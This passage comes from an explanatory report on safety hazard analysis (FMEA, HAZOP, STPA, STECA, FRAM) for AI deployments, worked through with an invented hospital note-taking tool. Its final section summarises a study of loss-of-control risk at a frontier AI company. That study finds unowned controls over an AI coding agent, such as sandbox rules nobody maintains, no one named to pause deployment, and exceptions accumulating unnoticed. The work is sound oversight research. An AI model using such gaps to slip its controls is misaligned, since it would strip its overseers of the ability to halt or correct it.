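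A HAZOP team might still find the gap with another guide word, "other than", which means that something else happens instead of what the designers intended. The vendor's tool does have an exchange with the developer's service, in which it requests a model by name and receives a draft. Applying "other than" to that exchange raises the possibility that a different model wrote the draft, which leads quickly to the missing re-test. But the exchange has to be on the team's list, and a vendor that studies only its own software may leave it off by treating the developer's service as a fixed input.

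The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) contrasts HAZOP, which goes item by item and procedure by procedure, with the Structured What-If Checklist Technique (SWIFT), in which experienced people ask "what if?" about complete systems or subsystems. "What if the model changes?" is a natural question in a SWIFT session, but whether anyone asks it depends on who takes part and what is on their checklist.

### Putting the interfaces on the list

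The standard remedy is interface hazard analysis, which examines each connection between components as if it were a component itself. For an AI deployment the connections between parties belong on the list too, including notices and test results as well as data. The analysis can proceed as follows:

1. Draw a grid with every party both down the side and along the top.
2. In each cell, write what passes from the first party to the second.
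3. Ask what the receiver needs in order to do its own tasks safely, and what it assumes about the sender.
4. Apply failure modes or guide words to each item.
5. Name a party to send each item and a party to notice if it doesn't arrive.

Some cells for the hospital might read:

| From | To | What passes now | What the receiver also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Product vendor | Drafted text | Notice before the model changes |
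| Product vendor | Hospital | The tool and its version number | Test results for the model now in use |
| Clinician | Product vendor | Nothing | A count of corrected doses |
| Model developer | Hospital | Nothing | Notice of the change, directly or through the vendor |

The empty cells are the most useful ones here, because they prompt the team to ask whether something should pass between two parties. A full grid includes every pair, whereas a list of existing interfaces would leave out the developer and the hospital, which may have no contract with each other.

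Serious faults at interfaces can go unnoticed for a long time. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) cites England's national breast screening IT, where incompatible systems and a failed backup check affected 122,000 women over nine years.

The work grows quickly with the number of parties. Five parties have 20 one-way connections, and at 15 minutes each the grid takes five hours. Twenty parties have 380, which would take 95 hours. A team can skip some cells, but these may be the ones that nobody thinks about.

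Checking parts in pairs also misses harm that arises only from three or more parts together, as in Neumann and Singh's workplace chatbot. If the vendor fills in the grid alone, the hospital's cells will contain the vendor's guesses.

### England's paired safety standards

Health care in England has a formal arrangement for passing hazards from one organisation to another. It rests on two Data Coordination Board standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy them. Each standard requires a clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety, to oversee the work. Each also requires a hazard log, a running record of hazards, their causes, the controls and the remaining risk. A clinical safety case then presents the argument, based on this evidence, that the product is safe enough to use.

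A product needs only one DCB0129 safety case, but every hospital must do its own DCB0160 assessment, because the same tool may pose different risks in different places. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) explains that the manufacturer must give the deploying organisation its safety case report and tell it about any "transferred risk control measures", meaning controls the manufacturer relies on the deployer to carry out. The deployer must then assess and implement them.

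NHS England's *Clinical safety*, a page about a national booking and referral programme, requires suppliers and care providers to copy the risks transferred to them into their own hazard logs and put the stated controls in place. The *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, written for a standard on referral information, has a separate section for hazards transferred to implementation.

This arrangement addresses the unstated control behind the vendor's score of 72. The vendor would have to list "the clinician checks each dose" as a transferred control, and the hospital would have to decide whether its clinicians can do that. If they have one minute for a note that needs three, the hospital should find this out before approving the tool.

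The hazard log can still obscure who does what. The consultancy Safehand points out in *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6* (2025) that the standards don't define "existing controls", a column in NHS England's template, and that organisations fill it in very differently. A vendor could enter the clinician's check as an existing control and use it to lower the initial risk without asking whether the check exists.

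The chain may also start too late to cover the model change. The standards define a health IT system as one that provides electronic information for health and social care purposes. The vendor's tool fits that definition, but the general-purpose language model it rents probably doesn't. The vendor must reassess its product after changes, and the hospital must consider the risks of updates, but neither duty helps much if the model's developer tells nobody about the change.

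#### What the guidance on note-taking tools asks

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* applies the standards to tools like the hospital's. It tells care organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer, complete the DCB0160 documents and obtain the supplier's DCB0129 report. Users must review and approve the output before anyone acts on it. The guidance also lists overreliance on the tool as a risk, which implies that this review can fail.

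Its most useful instruction for the invented hospital is that organisations should audit notes continuously and collect and analyse their own data, independently of the manufacturer. Thorough audits could serve the same purpose as the weekly sample of notes described earlier.

The instruction on changes is less helpful. Organisations are asked to review changes in functionality to see whether they alter the product's regulatory status, but a new model that writes the same kind of note slightly less accurately may change neither the functionality nor the regulatory status.

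NHS England also runs a registry of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and it makes only preliminary checks that their entries are complete. It plans to publish example hazard logs and safety cases for these tools during 2026 and 2027. Adding a row for "the underlying model changes" to those examples would be an easy way to get every hospital that uses them to consider the question.

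#### How many organisations comply

Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. 204 replied, and 178 said how many digital tools they used, for a total of 14,747 deployments. A product used at ten hospitals counted as ten deployments because each hospital needs its own assessment. Some organisations couldn't say which tools had safety cases, so the shares below are based on between 8,500 and 9,300 deployments and don't add up to exactly 100%.

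| Safety case on record | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Both manufacturer's and deployer's | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| Deployer's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

These figures cover digital tools in general, not just AI tools. They also count documents, and some organisations may have assessed a tool and lost the paperwork, so "no safety case on record" is safer wording than the paper's occasional "no risk assessment". Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the quality of the safety cases they counted, and they mention some that were barely adapted templates or that nobody updated after the system changed.

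The replies include a clear case of an organisation assuming that another party was handling a control. It wrote that it didn't request the DCB0129 document when buying systems because "suppliers should provide this by default", and it didn't record whether they had. Another organisation said it reviewed old systems only after a serious incident or when they were developed further.

Full compliance is possible, at least on paper. Thirteen organisations reported both safety cases for every tool they used, and the largest had 50 tools. But safety officers typically receive only nine to 12 hours of training, much of it online, and they may have to challenge senior managers in the middle of a purchase. Flashman (2026), in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*, argues that the standards are the right instrument but have become a paperwork exercise for procurement.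 He wants safety officers to have more time, authority and protection, without which they are responsible for risks they lack the means to manage.

#### Revision in 2026

The 2018 versions of both standards are still active in late 2026. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes the current legal duty as "have regard to", although people often call the standards mandatory. Newer legislation allows a "must comply" duty and extends it to IT providers, and NHS England expects future versions to use these powers. That could eventually strengthen vendors' duty to follow DCB0129, but it would apply to model developers only if the revised scope included them.

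NHS England held 11 focus groups in 2025, and all of them identified gaps in the standards' scope, including AI governance, complex interactions between systems and collaboration across organisations. It then held a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026 and asked whether the standards should cover integration with third-party systems and accountability for risks that can transfer across systems. It has not yet published revised standards.

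A separate National Commission on regulating AI in health care reported in September 2026. It found that current approaches largely suit products that stay fairly stable and are easier to assess at a single point in time, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations in October, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing*.

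The Commission favours sharing responsibility across the health system. Health Innovation Network, in *Aligning vision and reality*, accepts this but considers poorly defined responsibility the biggest risk, and asks for explicit roles that don't overlap. It would define roles for manufacturers, NHS England, care providers and clinicians, but not a separate role for a company that supplies a model to the manufacturer.

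## How does STPA find a control that nobody is exercising?

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst first writes down what must not happen, then works back to the duties that would prevent it. For each duty, the analyst looks for the party responsible, the commands that party can give and the information it acts on. If there is no such party, the analyst has found a control gap, even if every component works and everyone follows the procedures. An FMEA or HAZOP team begins with components or steps that already exist, so a task that nobody does may give the team nothing to examine.

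### Accidents as failures of control

STPA applies an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Leveson proposed in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* and developed in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). In older models, an accident is a chain of failures. For example, moisture corrodes a tank, the weakened tank bursts, and fragments hit a worker. Engineers try to make one of these failures less likely or put a barrier between two of them. In STAMP, an accident happens when nobody and nothing enforces a constraint, which is a condition that must hold for the system to stay safe. The cause can be a broken part or a missing instruction.

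A controller enforces a constraint by giving commands to a process and receiving feedback from it. It chooses commands based on its *process model*, which is what it currently takes to be true of the process. This model can be a person's belief or a program's stored value.

The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, crashed because its computer had a wrong process model. The lander's legs vibrated as they unfolded during the descent, and sensors in the feet signalled a touchdown. The computer therefore registered that the lander was on the ground and shut down the engines about 40 metres up. The sensors, the computer and the engines all worked as specified. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) adds that the software lacked a requirement to keep the engines on until there was a current signal of landing, and that a safety assessment based on failures had missed this omission.

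The hospital's process model goes wrong in a similar way. Its managers believe they are running the tool they approved, but that belief becomes false when the developer changes the AI model, even though nothing has broken.

### Step 1: name the losses and hazards

The parties, and ideally the people affected, first agree which losses to prevent. The hospital might choose two:

- L-1: A patient dies or suffers a serious injury.
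- L-2: Someone with no right to see it reads a patient's private information.

The first resembles the opening entry in an analysis of electronic health records by Kim (2025), in *Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*. The analyst then lists the hazards and links each one to its losses:

- H-1: A patient record contains a wrong dose. [L-1]
- H-2: A patient record lacks a note that a clinician needs. [L-1]
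- H-3: A note is in the wrong patient's record. [L-1, L-2]

Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. Each should describe the whole system and be something its designers can influence. At a nuclear power plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but wind blowing towards the city is not. "The model changes" would be a poor entry on the hospital's list because it is only one cause of H-1. A badly edited instruction from the vendor could produce the same wrong doses, and an analyst who had listed the model change as the hazard might never look for that instruction.

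The analyst inverts each hazard to get a constraint. H-1 gives "patient records must not contain a wrong dose". It also gives a second constraint in case the first fails: someone must find and correct any wrong dose in a record before anyone prescribes from it.

These constraints are still too broad to assign to anyone, so the analyst asks what has to be under control to prevent the hazard. For an aircraft that might hit something on the ground, Leveson and Thomas answer with deceleration, acceleration and steering. For a wrong dose, the answers might be drafting and checking. Drafting leads to a more specific constraint:

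- C-1: The rate of wrong doses in drafts must stay below an agreed limit for as long as the hospital uses the tool. [H-1]

Nobody had to think of a model change to write C-1. It follows from the hazard, and it applies whatever causes the errors.

### Step 2: draw the control structure

The control structure is a diagram of who controls what. Commands point down, feedback points up, and a controller's height on the page indicates its authority. The hospital's diagram has the writing of notes at the bottom and five controllers above it:

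| Controller | Commands | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Approve the tool, suspend the tool, tell clinicians when to use it | Approval papers, complaints, incident reports |
| Clinician | Correct, sign or reject a draft | The draft, the patient and the conversation |
| Product vendor | Release a new version, change the tool's instructions to the model | Drafts in its own tests |
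| Records supplier | Open, close or redirect the connection | Confirmation of where each note went |
| Model developer | Change the model | Results of its own general tests |

An arrow on the diagram means that a party can send a command or a report, whether or not anyone obeys or reads it. Much of the later analysis concerns cases in which no one does.

Leveson and Thomas observe that drawing the diagram sometimes makes a flaw immediately obvious. Here, the developer can change the model but can't see what happens to the hospital's notes. The clinician who sees the notes can't change the model. The developer's command also takes effect inside the tool without passing through the vendor or the hospital.

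#### Where the missing owner appears

The analyst next divides the constraints into responsibilities and assigns each one to a controller. For each responsibility, the analyst asks what information the controller needs to carry it out and what feedback would provide that information. In the handbook's aircraft example, a computer has to pulse the brakes during a skid. To detect the skid, it needs feedback on the speed of the wheels.

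For the hospital, the result might be:

| Responsibility | Controller | What it must know | Feedback at present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send each note to the right record [H-3] | Records supplier | Where the note went | Delivery confirmation |
| Correct a wrong dose before signing [H-1] | Clinician | The dose actually prescribed | The conversation and the draft |
| Decide whether a new model version may draft notes [C-1] | **None** | That the model has changed, and how often it gets doses wrong in this tool | **None** |
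| Suspend the tool if dose errors pass the limit [C-1] | Hospital | The current rate of wrong doses | Complaints and incident reports, often late |

The third row shows a responsibility that no controller has. C-1 requires someone to decide on new versions, because the developer's command "change the model" could push the error rate over the limit. The last column also has a gap, because nobody outside the developer receives feedback when the model changes.

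Re-testing got a row in the RACI chart only because someone at the meeting happened to ask about model changes. In STPA, analysts find it by comparing a constraint with the list of commands. Leveson and Thomas tell reviewers to check the responsibilities "for conflicts and gaps". Reviewers can do this by identifying the controller that enforces each constraint.

Writing "hospital" in the empty cell would only make the hospital an owner without the means to exercise the control, because the feedback cell would still be empty. The fourth row has a milder form of this problem, since the hospital relies on complaints to learn that it should suspend the tool.

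### Step 3: test each command

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular situation. The analyst considers four ways this can happen: the controller doesn't give the command, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or keeps it up too long. Two commands from the hospital case show how this works.

| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or kept up too long |
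|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve this model version (controller: **none**) | Nobody rules on a new version that is already drafting notes [H-1] | The approver accepts a version whose dose errors exceed the limit [H-1] | The approver accepts a version before the dose test has finished [H-1] | The approval stays in force after the developer has changed the model [H-1] |
| Suspend the tool (controller: hospital) | The hospital leaves the tool running while dose errors exceed the limit [H-1] | The hospital suspends the tool during clinics that have no other way to take notes [H-2] | The hospital suspends the tool weeks after errors passed the limit [H-1] | The hospital ends the suspension before anyone has re-tested the tool [H-1] |

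Leveson and Thomas give each entry a fixed form: the controller, the type of error, the command, the situation and the hazard. For "approve this model version", the analyst can't name the controller, so an analyst who missed the empty cell in step 2 can still notice the gap here.

The last cell of the first row describes a lapsed control, and an analyst could easily miss it. The hospital's approval remains in force until someone withdraws it, but an analyst who treats approval as a single event, like pressing a button, may write "not applicable" because a single event has no duration. Leveson and Thomas advise checking every "not applicable" for this reason. The analyst could instead find the same problem by treating "withdraw approval" as a separate command and asking what happens if nobody gives it, but only if that command is on the list.

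The analyst must also describe the real situation rather than what the controller believes. For example, "The hospital leaves the tool running while dose errors exceed the limit" is correct. Ending that sentence with "because it thinks the error rate is normal" instead would mix in a cause, which belongs in step 4.

The analyst also cannot cross out an entry just because a safeguard exists, such as the clinician's check that the vendor's low FMEA score relied on. Leveson and Thomas rule this out because a safeguard may not work in the worst case, and nobody would deliberately design a controller to behave unsafely because a backup exists. The resulting list is longer and does not show how likely each entry is.

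The analyst then reverses each entry into a requirement for a particular controller. For example, the hospital must suspend the tool within a fixed time after dose errors pass the limit. If the tool drafts 400 notes a day and one in 100 has a wrong dose, a two-day deadline would allow about eight drafts with a wrong dose, compared with 56 if the hospital took two weeks. STPA shows when no deadline has been set, but not how long it should be.

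### Step 4: write the scenarios

A loss scenario describes what could cause an unsafe control action or prevent a correct command from taking effect. The hospital's analyst might write one of each kind.

*An old approval stays in force.* The developer replaces the model overnight and keeps its name. The tool's version number stays the same, so the hospital's rule does not call for a new approval, and its managers believe that the tool is the one they approved. No notice arrives because nobody has a duty to send one. Nobody re-tests the tool, wrong doses rise to one note in 100, and some of them get past the clinicians and into patient records. [H-1]

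*A suspension doesn't take full effect.* An audit reveals the rise in errors, and the hospital emails its clinicians to stop using the tool. Nobody asks the records supplier to close the connection. A clinician returning from leave hasn't read the email and keeps signing drafts, so wrong doses still enter the record even though the hospital gave the right command. [H-1]

The handbook lists four reasons a process model may be wrong. Feedback may be incorrect, the controller may misread or ignore it, it may arrive late or never, or the system may have no such feedback. The first scenario is an example of the fourth, so an analyst who considered only the other three might propose a faster or clearer version of a notice that the hospital doesn't have.

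Lack of time can also appear at this step. Leveson and Thomas list being busy with another task among the reasons a controller ignores correct feedback, which applies to the clinician who has one minute for a note that needs three.

A scenario has to show how its causes combine. Leveson and Thomas warn that a bare list, such as "late notice, busy clinician, unchanged version number", would leave this out and turn the analysis back into something like FMEA.

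#### A stricter way to generate scenarios

Step 3 gives every entry a fixed form, whereas writing scenarios can feel ad hoc by comparison. Thomas therefore sets out a stricter procedure for step 4, which he and others have tested in various forms since about 2016. It divides the scenarios into four classes. For the suspension command they might look like this:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| The feedback is right, but the controller acts wrongly | Incident reports show the rise, but nobody at the hospital adds them up |
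| The feedback is wrong or missing | Clinicians correct wrong doses without reporting them |
| The controller gives the right command, but it doesn't arrive properly | The email doesn't reach a clinician on leave |
| The command arrives, but the process doesn't respond properly | The tool is off, but drafts already in the queue still enter the record |

The first two examples look the same from outside, since in both the hospital fails to suspend the tool, but they need different remedies. If nobody adds up the reports, the hospital must give someone that task. Doing so wouldn't help if there are no reports, because that person would have nothing to add up.

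After each scenario, Thomas has the analyst consider changes to the control structure, such as a new controller, new feedback or a new responsibility. For the old approval, the hospital could appoint someone to decide on model versions, and the vendor could supply the feedback by running a weekly dose test, which would help even if the developer never announced anything. For the failed suspension, the remedy is a command that closes the connection itself, so safety no longer depends on every clinician reading an email.

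In *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (2024), Thomas reports that the stricter procedure depends less on who does the analysis but takes longer to teach. Analysts also need help from people who know the system. On one real project, experts could explain in under 15 minutes why a controller might make a particular bad decision. For the first scenario, the hospital's analyst would need such an expert at the developer, who has no obligation to answer.

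### Several controllers of one process

The vendor's instructions and the developer's model both influence every draft, so the hospital's tool has no single controller. *Engineering a Safer World* draws on the researcher Leplat to distinguish two places where such arrangements go wrong: *overlap areas*, where two controllers act on the same process, and *boundary areas*, where they run separate processes that meet.

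At one iron and steel plant, accidents were frequent at the boundary between the blast furnace department and the transport department. When a signal that showed transport workers the state of the furnace stopped working, neither department repaired it, because each was waiting for the other to do so. Another researcher, Faverge, suggested that such problems get worse as more levels of management separate the workers from a common manager, and the hospital and the developer have no common manager.

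The loss of a Milstar military satellite is even closer to the hospital case. Its launch vehicle relied on a software tape with wrong data, and nobody had tested the software with the tape that flew. Each group involved in testing had assumed that another group was running that test, so the control gap was a control assumed to be elsewhere.

Overlap can also produce conflicting commands. In 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany after an on-board collision-avoidance system and a ground controller gave contradictory advice. One crew followed the system and the other the controller. If both had followed the same source, they would have avoided the collision. In the hospital, managers might suspend the tool, and the vendor's support desk, seeing it offline, might switch it back on.

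Leplat cited a study of the steel industry in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas where several groups worked together, although such areas were only a small percentage of the total. This is a reason to examine shared processes first in AI deployments, though figures from one industry can't establish the rate there.

Leveson and Thomas note that sharing control can sometimes be useful, because several operators who can each abort independently can react faster than a chain of command. The hospital and the vendor could therefore both have the power to suspend the tool, as long as only one of them can restart it.

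When assigning responsibilities in STPA, the analyst looks for conflicts as well as gaps. In one of the handbook's examples, four controllers at the same level of a company were supposed to coordinate a project, but nobody was responsible for the coordination. Leveson, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology*, likewise insist on defining interactions between systems at the same level, not only between a superior and a subordinate.

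The second point comes in step 4, where a controller's process model includes its beliefs about the other controllers. The analyst can ask both the vendor and the hospital, "Who do you think tests the tool after a model change?" If each names the other, this is a control assumed to be elsewhere. If both say "nobody", it is an unassigned control.

The hospital's gap also fits what Leplat called *asynchronous evolution*, in which one part of a system changes without the necessary changes elsewhere. The Ariane 5 rocket kept Ariane 4's guidance software but flew a different trajectory, and was lost shortly after launch. Leveson and Thomas require a hazard analysis of every planned change, but in the hospital case, the only party that plans the change has never seen the hospital's analysis.

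### What depends on the boundary

The four steps require the analyst to find a controller for every constraint and feedback for every responsibility, and to check each command against the four ways it can be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas say that these four types are provably complete, but the proof covers only the commands on the diagram. If "change the model" is missing from the diagram, nobody checks whether that command could be unsafe.

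The analyst chooses the system boundary, which determines what the analysis includes. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts over which the system's designers have some control. This makes sense for an aircraft manufacturer, but a hospital that followed the advice literally might exclude the developer, over which it has no control. The analysis would then omit the party whose command causes the problem.

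| Boundary | Parties on the diagram | What the analyst is likely to find |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's product | Vendor | Faults in the tool, with the model treated as a fixed input |
| The hospital's own contracts | Hospital, clinician, vendor, records supplier | Nobody measures the rate of wrong doses, but the reason it might change remains hidden |
| The whole deployment | All five parties | The developer's command, the missing decision on new versions and the missing notice |

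The second row shows an advantage of starting from hazards. Even if the developer is left off the diagram, C-1 requires the error rate to stay below the limit, so the analyst can discover that nobody is measuring it. Regular measurement would eventually reveal the effect of the new model. But the analyst would have no reason to ask for advance notice or continued access to the old version, because the developer, who could provide them, is not on the diagram.

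Analyses with wide boundaries have found ownership gaps in real health systems. For an STPA of American laboratory data, summarised by MIT's research partnership on these methods (PSAS), researchers interviewed 50 people from government agencies, laboratories, healthcare organisations and industry. The researchers found fragmented oversight and unclear accountability for data exchanges. They recommended assigning responsibility for regulatory gaps between agencies, a recommendation that an analysis of a single laboratory could hardly have reached.

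Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025) later studied software that supports clinical decisions at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, they identified seven recurring weaknesses, including clinical rules that lacked owners, and recommended new oversight roles. People who developed STPA took part in both studies, so the results show what experts can find with the method. Controlled tests would be needed to measure how often an ordinary hospital team would find the same gaps, and at what cost.

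Since 2025, researchers have also applied STPA to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). They have to decide whether the diagram covers only the developer or also its suppliers, outside testers and customers.

No rule guarantees that a diagram contains every relevant party. Analysts can use STECA, a method related to STPA, to look for missing controllers in a written plan, but it too is limited to what the plan covers. A simple precaution is to list everything that crosses the diagram's boundary and ask who could change each item without telling anyone inside. For example, a vendor that had treated the model as a fixed input would have to list the developer as a party that could change it.

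## Which methods look for missing owners in plans, poor coordination and drift?

STPA works best once a system's design is fairly detailed. Three related methods suit other situations: a system that exists only as a written plan, controllers that must act together, and controls that weaken gradually in everyday use.

| Method | The analyst's question | What the analyst works from |
|---|---|---|
| STECA | Does the plan give every safety duty to someone with the power and information to carry it out? | A written plan of operation |
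| STPA-Coordination | Do controllers that depend on each other have what they need to act together? | A control structure |
| FRAM | Could ordinary variation add up to harm even if every control works as designed? | Observation of real work |

STECA and STPA-Coordination share STPA's theory that accidents are failures of control. FRAM comes from a separate line of research. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied STECA, STPA and FRAM to a frontier AI company.

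### Checking a plan before anyone builds the system

A plan of operation, which engineers call a concept of operations, describes a future system's goals, its participants and how they will interact. It contains little technical detail and leaves many assumptions unwritten. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) cites a 1984 estimate that defence projects make 70–80% of the decisions affecting safety at this stage. Reversing those decisions later is expensive. Fleming's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (2015), developed Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) for such plans.

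The analyst first names the losses, hazards and constraints, as in STPA, and then works through the plan passage by passage. For each passage, the analyst notes the subject and decides whether it is a controller, a process under control, a sensor that reports on the process, or an actuator that carries out commands. The analyst also records what the subject does in that role and the reason for the classification. The passages gradually fill in a set of control loops, which the analyst joins into a control structure and checks in three ways:

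1. *Responsibilities.* Does at least one controller have the duty to enforce each constraint, and do any of its other goals conflict with that duty?
2. *Complete loops.* Does each controller have suitable goals, a way to act on the process, and feedback when the process changes?
3. *Coordination.* If several controllers affect the same process, could their commands conflict, or could they come to believe different things about it?

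Fleming and Leveson tried this on an American air traffic plan in which aircraft would follow computed paths that specify their position at each moment. The plan made air traffic controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart, so that duty had an owner. But controllers also had to keep each aircraft on its path, and the two duties conflict when another aircraft is in the way. Fleming and Leveson therefore wrote a requirement that keeping aircraft apart must take precedence in all procedures, software and displays.

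The coordination check showed that an aircraft might receive instructions from two sources, because air traffic controllers would negotiate paths with both the flight crew and the airline's operations staff. One remedy was for the airline to stop negotiating a set time before departure.

An official hazard analysis of the same plan had been much vaguer. It gave "human error" as the cause of one hazard and proposed extensive testing to deal with software errors. STECA's results were clearly more useful to a designer, but its inventors chose the examples, so the comparison doesn't show how many hazards STECA would miss.

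As an example of STECA, suppose the hospital's plan for the note-taking tool consists of these four sentences: The developer hosts the model. The vendor tests each new version of the tool. The hospital approves each version and suspends the tool if it becomes unsafe. Clinicians check and sign each note before they see the next patient.

*Responsibilities.* The plan covers new versions of the tool but not a change of model, so after a model change nobody is responsible for keeping wrong doses below the agreed limit. The plan's goals also conflict, because clinicians must check each note properly and also finish before the next patient.

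The hospital's loop has a goal (safe notes) and a command (suspend the tool), but it is incomplete because the plan doesn't provide for any report on how often doses are wrong. An analyst could notice this before the hospital signs a contract, when it is still fairly easy to demand a regular count of errors from the vendor.

Coordination is poor when the developer replaces the model without telling the vendor or the hospital, and both believe the old one is still running. The plan has no step at which they would find out. The developer could send an exact version identifier with each draft, and the vendor's tool could compare it with the version the vendor tested.

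### Controllers that have to act together

Johnson's 2017 MIT thesis, *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, focuses on coordination, which is one of STECA's three checks. Johnson argues that when decision-makers depend on one another, safety results partly from how well they coordinate, and that existing methods gave analysts little guidance on this. STPA-Coordination therefore adds steps to STPA, with four cases of flawed coordination to look for and nine elements of coordination to examine. A companion method, CAST-Coordination, applies the same ideas to past accidents.

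The elements of coordination include communication, authority, feedback, predictability and common understanding. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, stress that coordination is not the same as communication. For example, the hospital and the vendor could exchange emails every week and still fail to coordinate if each thinks the other has the authority to approve a new model.

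*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a Norwegian training course for drone operators. Trainees alternated between the roles of mission operator, who gave the drones their tasks, and vehicle operator, who handled launches, landings and batteries. They sometimes misjudged whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, particularly when changing roles, and this delayed tasks. They also missed information when there were too many alerts. The drones' emergency procedures worked reliably, but operators were unsure which sensor a drone would prioritize or whether it would continue its task.

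A RACI chart would probably not have revealed the confusion over orders, because both roles were filled. But an operator receiving a message couldn't always tell whether it was an order. Stensrud and colleagues proposed changing the operators' screens to show task status and authority more clearly, and providing more training with realistic scenarios.

Johnson compared STPA-Coordination with an official hazard analysis of flying unmanned aircraft alongside other military and civil aircraft. Johnson also compared CAST-Coordination with the official reports on a 2003 friendly-fire incident involving a Patriot missile in the Iraq war. Both methods produced additional findings. But Johnson invented both methods, and causes are easier to find when the analyst already knows how an incident ended. The Norwegian study had no comparison group, and its detailed results come from two sessions on one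 day.

The method also takes time. Pennington and colleagues spent 54 hours using systems engineering software to model one case, a "loyal wingman" (an uncrewed aircraft that accompanies a crewed one). A simpler analysis on paper might be quicker. Another MIT thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, presents a variant called STPA-Teaming and links its results directly to system design decisions.

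### Ordinary variation that builds up

Even if a plan gives every duty an owner and the owners coordinate well, people adapt how they work, and controls may weaken as a result. Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), set out in a 2012 book, is meant for this kind of problem. The analyst describes a system as a set of activities, called functions, and gives each one up to six aspects. For the clinician's check of a note, they might be:

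| Aspect | Meaning | The clinician's check |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the activity, or what it transforms | The draft |
| Output | The result | The signed note |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The consultation is over |
| Resource | What it uses | The clinician's time |
| Control | What regulates it | The hospital's rules on checking drafts |
| Time | Deadlines and other time limits | The next appointment |

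The output of one activity can be an input, a control or any other aspect of another. For instance, the signed note is an input when a second clinician prescribes from it. The analyst considers how the quality and timing of each output normally vary, then asks what would happen if several were at the worse end of their acceptable range at once. "Resonance" means a harmful combination of this kind, in which no single activity has failed.

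FRAM is meant for analysing work as people actually do it, so the analyst should observe that work, as Sommerville's colleagues did with the allocation of hospital beds. Carlucci and colleagues point out that FRAM assumes people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions. It isn't designed for cases where a person or an AI system deliberately tries to get around a control.

### A frontier AI company on paper

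In a study published in June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues examine a generic company that develops frontier AI and uses an AI agent to write the company's own software. They focus on loss of control, which they define as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

No frontier developer publishes a plan of operation, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one. They combined safety frameworks, risk reports and other documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with two laws, California's SB 53 on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act. If they couldn't find who governed a control in these sources, they recorded an absence instead of guessing. But they assumed that the company followed practices that are universal in the industry. In a second pass, they compared the plan's requirements with independent research,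 press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each one as evidenced, violated or unknown.

The STECA model had 15 controllers: five AI systems, four pieces of security infrastructure and six human roles. It had 21 rows, each giving a controller, its command, the process under control and the feedback. From these rows, Carlucci and colleagues derived about 50 points on which the published plan was incomplete or inconsistent. The documents were fairly detailed about everyday enforcement, and the questions there mostly concerned quantities, such as whether human reviewers could keep up with the volume of code. The documents were much less detailed about governance, where three patterns stood out:

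| Pattern | What the public documents describe | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Action without a named executor | Maintaining the policy on which internal resources the model may use; assessing catastrophic risk and writing quarterly summaries; pausing, restricting or rerouting the model's use; reporting safety incidents | Who does each of these, and on what feedback |
| Enforcement without a policy author | Access control, a list of permitted commands, automated security tests, and sandboxes (restricted environments in which the agent runs) | Who writes and maintains the rules that each one enforces |
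| Power to widen but not to narrow | Authorising temporary internal deployment before a full audit | Who can reduce the scope of deployment again |

Two of the four actions without an executor are legal duties. SB 53 requires the company to assess catastrophic risk and summarize it quarterly, and to report safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The company therefore owns these duties legally, but outsiders can't find out which role or team inside it carries them out.

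The missing policy authors matter because an enforcement mechanism can work perfectly while applying an outdated rule. Suppose staff grant the agent 50 small exceptions over a year, each for a good reason. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they could approve every change without noticing how far the exceptions have loosened the policy. The control would then have lapsed without any single decision causing it.

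Carlucci and colleagues report that an executive-level safety officer can authorise deployment before a full audit, but that no counterpart has the authority to narrow it. However, another row of their model gives the same officer the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The gap is therefore probably only that nobody is named to pause or restrict a running deployment when confidence in the AI model falls, which is narrower than the summary suggests. This is also one of the four actions without an executor, so the patterns overlap and shouldn't be counted as separate gaps.

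The feedback column had smaller gaps. The documents gave no source of information for either of the safety officer's powers. Employees could report worrying behaviour by a model, but the documents described no way for them to learn what happened to their report.

#### How controls could weaken together

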